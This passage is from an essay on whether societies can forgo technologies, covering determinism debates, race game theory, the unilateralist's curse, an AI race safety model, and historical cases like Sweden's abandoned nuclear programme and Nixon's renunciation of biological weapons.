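The evidence from convergence is thin. Eurasia and the Americas provide only two largely separate histories, and anyone who compares them can choose which similarities to list. Spain had ocean-going ships, steel and guns in 1519, and the Aztecs did not. The Aztecs might have developed all of these eventually, but the difference in timing helped Spain to conquer them. It is also unclear whether most problems have only one efficient solution. To support his sequence, Heilbroner quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Gilfillan was arguing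 that inventions arrive in groups that serve the same purpose, but his count also suggests that many people can share a purpose and achieve it by different means.

### Can one person's decision change the course?

Critics of the essay also object that a single decision sometimes changes the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and greatly changed how technology developed. The critics infer that the effects of many such moments, across many technologies, will add up and make possible histories diverge.

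This goes too far, because small differences can cancel out as well as accumulate. Nobody can forecast the weather in Vienna for a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Simultaneous invention is evidence that some differences between inventors do cancel out, since the second inventor makes up for the loss of the first. *Human agency at stake*, an essay that answers these critics, makes the stronger claim that the needs of production drive history regardless of who is in power. But production had little to do with Petrov's judgement. One person's decision probably matters most when few others could make it and nobody can reverse it, which is much truer of a launch order than of the invention of the telephone.

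### Technologies that nobody can forgo

The essay opens with a claim about all technology, but its later argument covers only technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues set nuclear power aside because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job, and they take nuclear weapons as the real test. They concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any meaningful advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

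Their other examples are attempts to control the printing press, the export of British industrial machinery and, in the 1990s, strong encryption. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but failed to curtail Protestantism. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad, and encryption software spread over the internet despite American restrictions. In each case an authority tried and failed to restrict a technology that other people were eager to use. None of the examples involves developers trying and failing to refuse a technology themselves.

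Drago calls the argument unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people develop had a decisive advantage, and that any technology they forgo had an advantage that was too small or too slow. The objection has force, because the essay gives no measure of "quick" or "overwhelming", and its treatment of cloning looks like an exception made after the fact. To test the claim, a researcher could rank technologies by the advantage that governments and firms expected before deciding whether to develop them, then check how often they gave up those near the top. Several clear cases of lasting abandonment there would count heavily against Barnett and colleagues. Without such a ranking, their claim is plausible but vague.

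They also have to show that AI which replaces workers belongs in this class. Their example is cleaning rooms. A person with better tools can clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They infer that in nearly every job, full automation will eventually outcompete tools that assist people. Drago hopes that assistive tools can stay competitive, partly because they have more individual customers and so more chances to improve. He admits he can't guarantee it, and some of his case relies on how poorly AI agents performed in 2025, which is a weak basis for a claim about the long run. Even if full automation is more productive, a country or group of countries might still be able to forgo it, depending mostly on how rivals would respond.

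Drago also finds it odd that a company recruits engineers to bring about something inevitable. The two are compatible, though, since Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten full automation. They want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Their account does imply that people have some choice over when it arrives.

### Why the scale matters

The political scientist Allan Dafoe treats technological determinism as a family of claims about how independently technology develops and how strongly it shapes society. Heilbroner and the founders of Mechanize both make claims of this kind, but Heilbroner's are much weaker. Dafoe also thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often study history at different scales. Determinism is more plausible over centuries and whole civilisations than over decades and single designs.

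There are good reasons to expect technology to follow a more fixed course over centuries than over a decade. Over centuries, if one inventor fails or one ruler imposes a ban, many other people have time to try. Competition also has more time to push societies into adopting new technologies. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that technology only opens the door and military and economic competition "forces us through". Within a decade, one laboratory's budget or one election can make a large difference.

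The electric light illustrates both scales. Kelly reports that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The inventors used different filaments, wires, bases and strengths of current. By the late nineteenth century somebody was almost certain to produce a working bulb, though Edison's design could not have been deduced from the state of the science.

Most attempted refusals concern a particular technology over a few decades, so the strongest evidence for determinism doesn't bear directly on them. Their limited scope doesn't guarantee success, though. If many wealthy actors want a technology badly enough, it may arrive within a decade whatever its opponents do.

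### What stays open if the technology is coming anyway

Even if Bostrom's conjecture is true and every important capability will eventually arrive, the timing, order, form and ownership of technologies can still vary. People have reason to care about these differences, just as they care a great deal about when and how they die even though death is certain.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, compares this with the end of the British Empire. It argues that Britain was always going to lose its largest colonies because it was too small to run them for ever. But America left early and by force, Canada and Australia left gradually, and the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All of them became independent, and how they did so still affects them. The essay also argues that people who speed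 up a technology leave society less time to prepare, and can't excuse themselves by saying that it was inevitable. Its author doesn't favour delay in general, and expects that resistance to self-driving cars, for example, would lead to more deaths.

The form of a technology matters to people who want to refuse it when the harm comes from one design and another would serve the same purpose. A different form helps much less when people fear the capability itself, as with a weapon that can destroy a city. Ownership can also vary, since the same industrial machines belonged to private shareholders in America and to the state in the Soviet Union, although Heilbroner thought both countries were developing some of the same social problems.

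Differential technological development, an idea that Drago traces to Bostrom, is a strategy for changing the order in which technologies arrive. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, so that the protection is ready in time. It does not require stopping any technology for ever. A vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus is far more useful than one that arrives a year after, even if the virus and the vaccine were both certain to exist eventually.

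Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded alternatives such as solar power until they could compete. Barnett and colleagues allow that people can choose between technologies when substitutes exist, so they might say that this example proves their point. But here people had to create the substitute. A technology that looks impossible to forgo today may become easier to give up if someone builds a good enough alternative.

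Early buyers can have a large influence on this process. If the cost of a solar panel falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the original. The first five cut it to about 33% and require only 3% of the production needed for all ten. They account for more than 3% of the spending, because early panels are more expensive, but a fairly small group of buyers or governments can still pay for much of the fall in cost. Later buyers may then switch without sharing any of the group's concerns.

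Renewable energy is still an imperfect model for refusal. Its supporters sped up one technology, and fossil fuels remained in use throughout. Drago's other main example, the American programme to land on the moon, also sped up technology, at great expense. The other half of the strategy is to slow dangerous technologies, and neither example shows that anyone can do this. People would also have to know in advance which technologies will protect and which will harm. This is often hard to tell, because research that helps a laboratory make a vaccine may also help someone make the virus.

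## Competition and the claim that someone else will build it

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that if they don't build it, someone else will. They could be right even if technology follows no fixed course, because rivalry can push people into building something all of them would rather do without.

### How rivalry selects technologies

Dafoe calls the theory behind this claim military-economic adaptationism. In this theory, competition works much like natural selection. States and firms differ in which technologies they adopt, whether by choice or by accident. Those with better weapons or cheaper products gain territory, customers or influence at the expense of the rest. The others then copy them or decline, until most of the survivors use the same effective technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on AI risk, quotes MacInnes and colleagues (2024) as saying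 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

The theory applies only when the rivalry is intense and the technology gives a real advantage soon enough to affect it. The losers must also lose their place, or at least fear losing it enough to copy the winners.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and do so faster when competition between states is stronger. If so, a refusal that would ruin a country in one decade might be survivable in another. Pressure also doesn't guarantee that a state adapts. After Western powers arrived in East Asia in the nineteenth century, Japan rapidly unified and modernised, while China gradually disintegrated. China's losses fit the theory, but they also show that a large state can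 fail to adapt for decades before it suffers the full consequences.

Losing a contest may also harm a state less than it used to. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* mentions that some international relations scholars think conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era. The Amish have done without cars for about a century and nobody has displaced them, because the state they live in protects them. Firms have less protection, and one that turns down a profitable product can go bankrupt within a few years.

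### Two games between rivals

Whether two rivals can stop together depends largely on what each would do if it knew the other had stopped. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to build a technology, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
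| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. A should therefore build regardless of what B does, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining.

Now suppose both come to believe that the technology carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 40 points, no matter who built it or whether both did. That is an expected loss of 2 points for each of them, everywhere except in the cell where both refrain:

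| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A builds | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to refrain if the other does. If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and only 2 by building. But if B builds, A still does better by building, because A faces the danger either way and would also fall behind by refraining.

In the assurance game, A mainly needs confidence that B will refrain. With these numbers, A should refrain if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. A credible promise or a good inspection can provide that confidence, and once both sides refrain, neither gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that B is refraining doesn't help, because A gets its best result by building while B refrains. The parties need to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 point for building. Inspections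 then matter only because nobody can punish a violation they don't know about. If the rivals face the same choice repeatedly, each can also threaten to build if the other does, but that threat won't deter a rival if the first to build wins permanently.

If both sides believe the evidence of danger, it can therefore stop them from building, even where an appeal to conscience may not. If only A accepts the 5% estimate, B will build anyway, and A, expecting this, will build too.

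Even rivals who agree about the danger can fail to stop. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the question had required ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler might not, and so they might have gone ahead.

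*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

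### One builder is enough

A technology stays unbuilt only if every actor capable of building it refuses. If *n* actors could build it and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each actor has a 10% chance of building, the chance that somebody builds is 19% with two actors, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. If ten of the twenty gave up the technology for good, the chance would still be 65%. For the chance to fall to 10% with all twenty still able to build, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to refrain.

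Bostrom is even more pessimistic about technologies that would let individuals cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use one to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take, and if one is enough, the remaining half could still do it.

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, but they rarely do, because they read the same research and hear about the same accidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that shared evidence alarms everyone, so that each of the twenty actors has only a 1% chance of building, and a 50% chance that it doesn't, so that each has a 19% chance. Each actor's average chance of building is still 10%, but the chance that somebody builds falls from 88% to 58%. If all the actors always made the same decision, that chance would be 10% regardless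 of their number. Correlation makes unanimous restraint more likely, but it also means that when restraint fails, more actors are likely to build.

Refusers can also try to reduce *n*. A chokepoint is an input or step controlled by so few actors that if they refuse, nobody else can proceed. Suppose all twenty actors need a machine that only two firms make, and each firm has an independent 10% chance of selling it. There is then a 19% chance that the machine is for sale, and about a 17% chance that somebody gets it and builds the technology.

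Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are a chokepoint of this sort, because their rarity limits who can build an atomic bomb. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery, and a government might have to confiscate window panes. He would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, since a cheaper and smaller enrichment plant would let more people build a bomb. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

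A determined minority has more power at a chokepoint than almost anywhere else, because a few refusers can be enough to block a technology. But they must give up the sales, and their refusal gives customers a strong reason to develop another source. Refusal probably works best when the input is physically hard to make, not merely when one firm got there first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may build a harmful technology even without rivalry. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse, in which a group of agents all want only what is good for everyone, but each makes random errors in estimating whether an initiative would be good. If each acts on her own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group, so the group goes ahead too often.

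Suppose the true value of the initiative is −1, and the errors in agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. With *p* = 0.16, the formula gives about a 50% chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead, and 58% for five, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

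One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The agents can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, by voting and respecting the result, or by requiring a higher estimate of an initiative's value before they act. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1, instead of above 0. For the initiative worth −1, this reduces the chance that someone goes ahead from 50% to about 9%.

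Deciding who should take part in a vote is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents may be unable to undertake the initiative only because they judged it a bad idea long ago and never developed the means. A vote limited to capable actors would exclude these early refusers and favour the enthusiasts.

The curse also applies in reverse, when any one agent can block an initiative. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. Someone who controls a chokepoint can have the same power. If many such people must all consent to each new technology, they will block good ones too often, for the same mathematical reason.

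The main objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Many advances began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether deferring to the group would have made the past better, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Their paper suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so heavily that the curse was a useful correction. The objection seems strong for new ideas, which others can criticise and reject, but weaker for a technology that nobody can take back.

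### How competition affects caution

Competition can affect how carefully people build as well as whether they build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, though it also fits other races in which the winner gains a lot. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

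If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because its own recklessness only matters if it wins, and it is less likely to win. Reducing safety still gives it a slightly better chance of beating the best of the others, and this benefit does not shrink in the same way.

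With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can have the opposite effect when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only the weaker teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

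Refusers can use the model to partly answer the claim that someone else will build it. Every team in the model is racing, so somebody always builds the technology, but refusing can still be worthwhile because it can make disaster less likely. In the top row of the table, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% if one of five teams drops out. These percentages come from invented parameters, and the benefit could disappear if the team's staff joined its rivals.

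### Strong governance and concentrated power

Bostrom doubts that voluntary restraint can protect the world for long. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

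He sees little hope in giving up technology in general, which would mean ending invention nearly everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research, if only to buy time. But even a small incentive could lead people to defect. He thinks a saving of less than 1% of annual income might get half the world's population to do something that would collectively devastate civilisation.

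For general protection, Bostrom wants policing that can stop any individual and global governance that can make states cooperate even when their vital security is at stake. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* concludes that the world stays vulnerable until it has both. The argument for global governance fits the prisoner's dilemma, since an authority above the rivals could punish any rival that builds. It also fits Dafoe's theory, since such an authority would weaken the rivalry that drives selection.

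The obvious objection is that this concentrates an enormous amount of power. Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software watches for suspicious activity. A government could use such a system against its critics, and if it ruled the whole world they would have nowhere to go. It could also build the technology it denied to everyone else, and a determined minority would have little chance of refusing that technology. Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides, though he adds that this does not mean they are minor.

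Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that more surveillance could also radicalise people and so increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. His most developed example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence of how common this would be. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify those that would by default destroy civilisation and avoid inventing them.

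Some critics overstate Bostrom's position. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a technology exists that would let one malicious person kill billions. Bostrom also holds that the case for surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. His argument does not imply that refusing a power station requires a world government.

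### When talk of a race creates one

Bostrom thinks that if only a few states could build a technology, a change in their attitudes to one another could help a great deal. He would worry much less about a first-strike weapon if the rivals trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do. Attitudes can also worsen, and leaders may help to start a race by talking about one.

In the assurance game above, each side refrains as long as it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refrain. Suppose speeches about a race lower each side's estimate from 60% to 40%. Both sides now build, although their payoffs haven't changed and both would have preferred that neither build. Each then sees the other building and concludes that the speeches were right, much as Merton's depositors believed the rumors were right when their bank failed.

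*AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that when leaders and intellectuals describe AI development as a winner-takes-all contest, they may hinder cooperation and make conflict worse. This is plausible but hard to test, because leaders also talk about a race when one has already begun. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would build even if nobody talked about a race, so better rhetoric would not be enough.

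Rivals need information to reassure each other, but Armstrong and colleagues found that information could increase the danger. The effect depends partly on the kind of information. Learning that a rival has decided to stop is reassuring, while learning that it is close behind is a reason to cut corners. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory has stopped may also find out how far it had got. But teams that keep everything hidden will find it harder to trust each other. The best inspection would show whether a rival is building and reveal as little as possible about how well it could, but the same equipment and records often show both.

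## Weapons that states gave up

A state that gives up a weapon may lose a war, which is worse than the financial loss a firm takes when it gives up a product. Military-economic adaptationism, the theory that competition forces rivals to copy whatever works, should therefore hold for weapons if it holds anywhere. The founders of Mechanize also took nuclear weapons as the real test of their claim that nobody can forgo a decisive technology.

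### How many states gave up the bomb

Maas's figure of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of them abandoned, covers programmes that states undertook and programmes they only considered. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts the two separately. He finds 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (In another summary of the same paper, Bleek gives 16 launches.)

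On these figures, 21 of the 31 countries that looked into the bomb, or about two-thirds, never got one. Of the 17 that launched a programme, seven never got a weapon and an eighth, South Africa, built bombs and then dismantled them, so just under half ended up without one. Not all of these eight gave up the bomb by choice. Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and international inspectors took apart what remained of Iraq's programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

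The categories are also open to dispute. One widely used dataset lists Argentina as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1978 to 1990, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans studied the case in detail and concluded that the country never had a weapons project. If he is right, Argentina should not be counted among the states that gave one up.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is fewer states than many people expected. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) reports that when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, observers regarded between fifteen and twenty countries as potential nuclear powers. But two dozen countries without the bomb have kept some of the means to make one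 as a hedge, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. They have refused the weapon so far, but could build one faster than a country starting from nothing.

### What Sweden could have built

Sweden has not fought a war since 1814, but its leaders thought a neutral country needed strong armed forces. It had a long coastline and a small population, and it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Bergenäs explains that small battlefield nuclear weapons became increasingly appealing because Sweden could never match Soviet conventional forces. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, the military command asked the new defence research agency, FOA, how Sweden might use the technology.

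FOA planned to make plutonium from Sweden's own low-grade uranium. It chose heavy-water reactors because they can run on natural uranium, so Sweden would not have to import enriched fuel under American export controls. The same reactors would serve the civilian energy programme. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) reports that by 1955 FOA considered a bomb technically feasible once it had the plutonium, and that its scientists aimed for 100 tactical weapons. According to *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (Piesing, 2024), the CIA judged in April 1957 that Sweden could produce some weapons within five years, and soon cut the estimate to four.

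Sweden never completed the production chain. In 1968 it still had no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and no secure supply of heavy water. One of its two heavy-water reactors never went into operation, and its fighter aircraft needed more work before they could carry the bombs. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that the programme could by then have produced weapons within a few years. The CIA had made roughly the same estimate in 1957.

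### The women's federation and the long postponement

Only a few politicians, officers and scientists knew of the plans until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were split, and their prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first in favour.

The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest voice against a Swedish bomb. Svenskt kvinnobiografiskt lexikon's *Inga Margarethe Thorsson* recounts how Ulla Lindström, the only woman in the cabinet, told Thorsson what the military wanted. Thorsson then informed the party executive that her federation would oppose the bomb. Colleagues accused the women of disloyalty, because an affiliated body was supposed to wait for the party to take a position. At a heated board meeting in February 1956, Erlander persuaded the party to postpone the decision until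 1958, and Thorsson and Lindström walked out in protest. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, Thorsson stayed in the organisation whose decision she wanted to change.

The women argued that nuclear weapons would make Sweden a target, and that a peaceful country could not contribute to the suffering they cause. Emma Rosengren, a researcher whom Piesing interviewed, says that opponents dismissed them as emotional women talking about things they didn't understand. Others soon joined them, and in 1958 a petition by 21 authors, academics and church leaders led to the Action Group Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons, known as AMSA. It sent well-known academics and cultural figures to debates and kept communists off its platforms so that nobody could discredit it by pointing to them. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and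 1959. Public support for the bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%.

Accounts differ on how quickly the opponents won inside the party. Theorin, who was later responsible for Swedish disarmament policy, recalls in *Ratificera kärnvapenavtalet* (2020) that their open protest, which was very unusual among Social Democrats, led to an inquiry that concluded Sweden should have no atomic weapons. In Jonter's account, the committee, chaired by Erlander and including Thorsson, reported in late 1959 only that parliament could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide. Svensk Tidskrift's *Ett steg i rätt riktning*, written as the report came out, supports Jonter, calling the report an attempt at compromise between irreconcilable views. The committee also ruled out research aimed directly at making weapons, but FOA went on studying designs and costs under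 the name of "protection research".

Erlander himself had begun to doubt the case for a bomb by 1957, after long conversations with physicists such as Niels Bohr. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, but not the public, that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. The National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* describes how a new supreme commander, Torsten Rapp, kept asking for money for nuclear weapons research in the mid-1960s and Erlander kept delaying. Meanwhile, Swedish diplomats helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Jonter and Rosengren call this a double-track policy, since Sweden wanted to keep the option of a bomb in case the talks failed. Sweden stopped planning for production in 1966 and signed the treaty on 19 August 1968.

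### How much cost and American protection explain

A Swedish bomb would be expensive, and its military supporters began to see that the money would come from their own budgets. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried about losing its new fighter. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* argues that Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional defences and a nuclear force all at once. The Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state, so the bomb had to compete with tanks and aircraft for funding. By 1965 the commander-in-chief was calling the decision a political matter and asking only for research funds.

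The United States made a Swedish bomb harder to build as well as less attractive. At the end of the 1950s it lowered the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than heavy-water reactors. Weapons-grade material is harder to get from the spent fuel of light-water reactors, and buyers of American uranium had to promise not to use it for weapons. Sweden's civilian programme switched to light-water reactors, and the military lost the reactors it had been counting on. Sweden also came to depend on American missile technology, which gave Washington another means of pressure.

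Swedish commanders also seem to have believed that American nuclear weapons would protect Sweden, which made it easier for them and for the Conservative Party to give up a Swedish bomb. In a 1960 document, the US National Security Council said America would be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack as part of a NATO or United Nations response. There was no formal agreement, and Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this position.

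These reasons might have been enough without Thorsson, but most of them grew strong only after her first protest. In 1956 the military was united in favour, the public was probably about evenly divided, and the United States had not yet adopted its firm policy of opposition. If the governing party had approved the project then, it would have committed money and reputations to it before the best reasons for stopping had appeared. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management, but Erlander kept postponing the decision partly because the opponents had made approval dangerous for his party.

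The federation had over 70,000 members by 1964, about 1% of the population. It probably helped to make Sweden postpone the decision instead of approving a bomb early. Cost, cheaper reactors and American policy then contributed to the decision not to build one. The case is less clear than Zwentendorf, where the voters alone kept a finished plant from starting. Sweden also gave up its own bomb partly because it thought another country's nuclear weapons would protect it from the Soviet Union.

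### The American decision on biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, learned about the programme in 1963, when he spent a summer advising the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, he asked why the country wanted anthrax weapons, and an officer told him they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason not to develop them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to kill as many people would mostly help countries and groups that could not afford them, and American research would show them how to do it.

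Meselson and several colleagues organised a petition asking President Johnson to review the policy, and about 5,000 scientists had signed it by early 1967. Johnson didn't change the policy. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became Richard Nixon's national security adviser and welcomed his views. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in March 1968 after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and members of Congress were also asking questions about chemical and biological weapons together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the biological programme, but the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, and a panel of the president's science advisers were ready to end it.

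On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and ordered the military to dispose of its stocks. In February 1970, after Meselson argued against an exception for toxins (the poisons that living things produce), Nixon gave those up too.

The minority here was a few scientists, who relied on access and a good argument more than on numbers. It is hard to say how much difference they made. Nixon was under attack over Vietnam and had his own reasons to want a popular disarmament measure, and he kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using there. Meselson probably made the renunciation come sooner and go further than it otherwise would have.

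Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread disease agents over very large areas. But infection takes days to disable an army, the wind can change, and the United States had another way to deter an attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the country, it would respond with nuclear weapons. On this reasoning, the United States did better by stopping whether or not the Soviet Union stopped too, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. This helps to explain why Nixon asked for nothing in return.

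### The Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation it set up in the early 1970s. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

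In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson examined their account in the 1980s and wrongly judged it plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the release and showed that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. By then a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

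The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so it could have stopped for the same reason as the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, wrote that despite America's example and a signed treaty, he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating. A government can refuse a weapon more easily when it has a substitute, but it may still want both.

The United States did not resume making biological weapons even after it learned that its main rival had been building them for years. This counts against the simplest form of adaptationism. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that biological weapons gave a nuclear power too little advantage to force any state to build them.

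### Did Japan give up the gun?

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. The best-known account is Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths were soon making their own. Perrin argues that Japan had more guns than any European country by the end of the century, and then slowly went back to the sword. The shoguns required gunmakers to have licences and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin attributes the change partly to the size and pride of the samurai warrior class, who disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and partly to the difficulty of invading Japan. He wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a country can choose to give up a technology.

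Many historians of Japan reject this account. The shogunate and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries and went on training men to use them. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, a generation after the supposed turn away from them. The historian David Howell has described how villagers also owned large numbers of guns, which they used against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Officials registered and restricted these guns but treated them largely as farm tools. The Tokugawa state therefore controlled who could have a gun and what for, but it did not ban guns.

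Perrin has better support for his claim that Japanese military firearms changed little over two centuries while European ones improved a great deal. But the Tokugawa had defeated their domestic rivals and faced no serious foreign enemy, so they had little reason to pay for better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy modern weapons. As adaptationists would predict, improvement stalled when the rivalry ended and resumed when it returned.

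The samurai were a minority, but they were the rulers, and they restricted other people's guns while keeping their own. As long as there was peace, they gave up very little by doing this.

### Whether anyone gave up a decisive weapon

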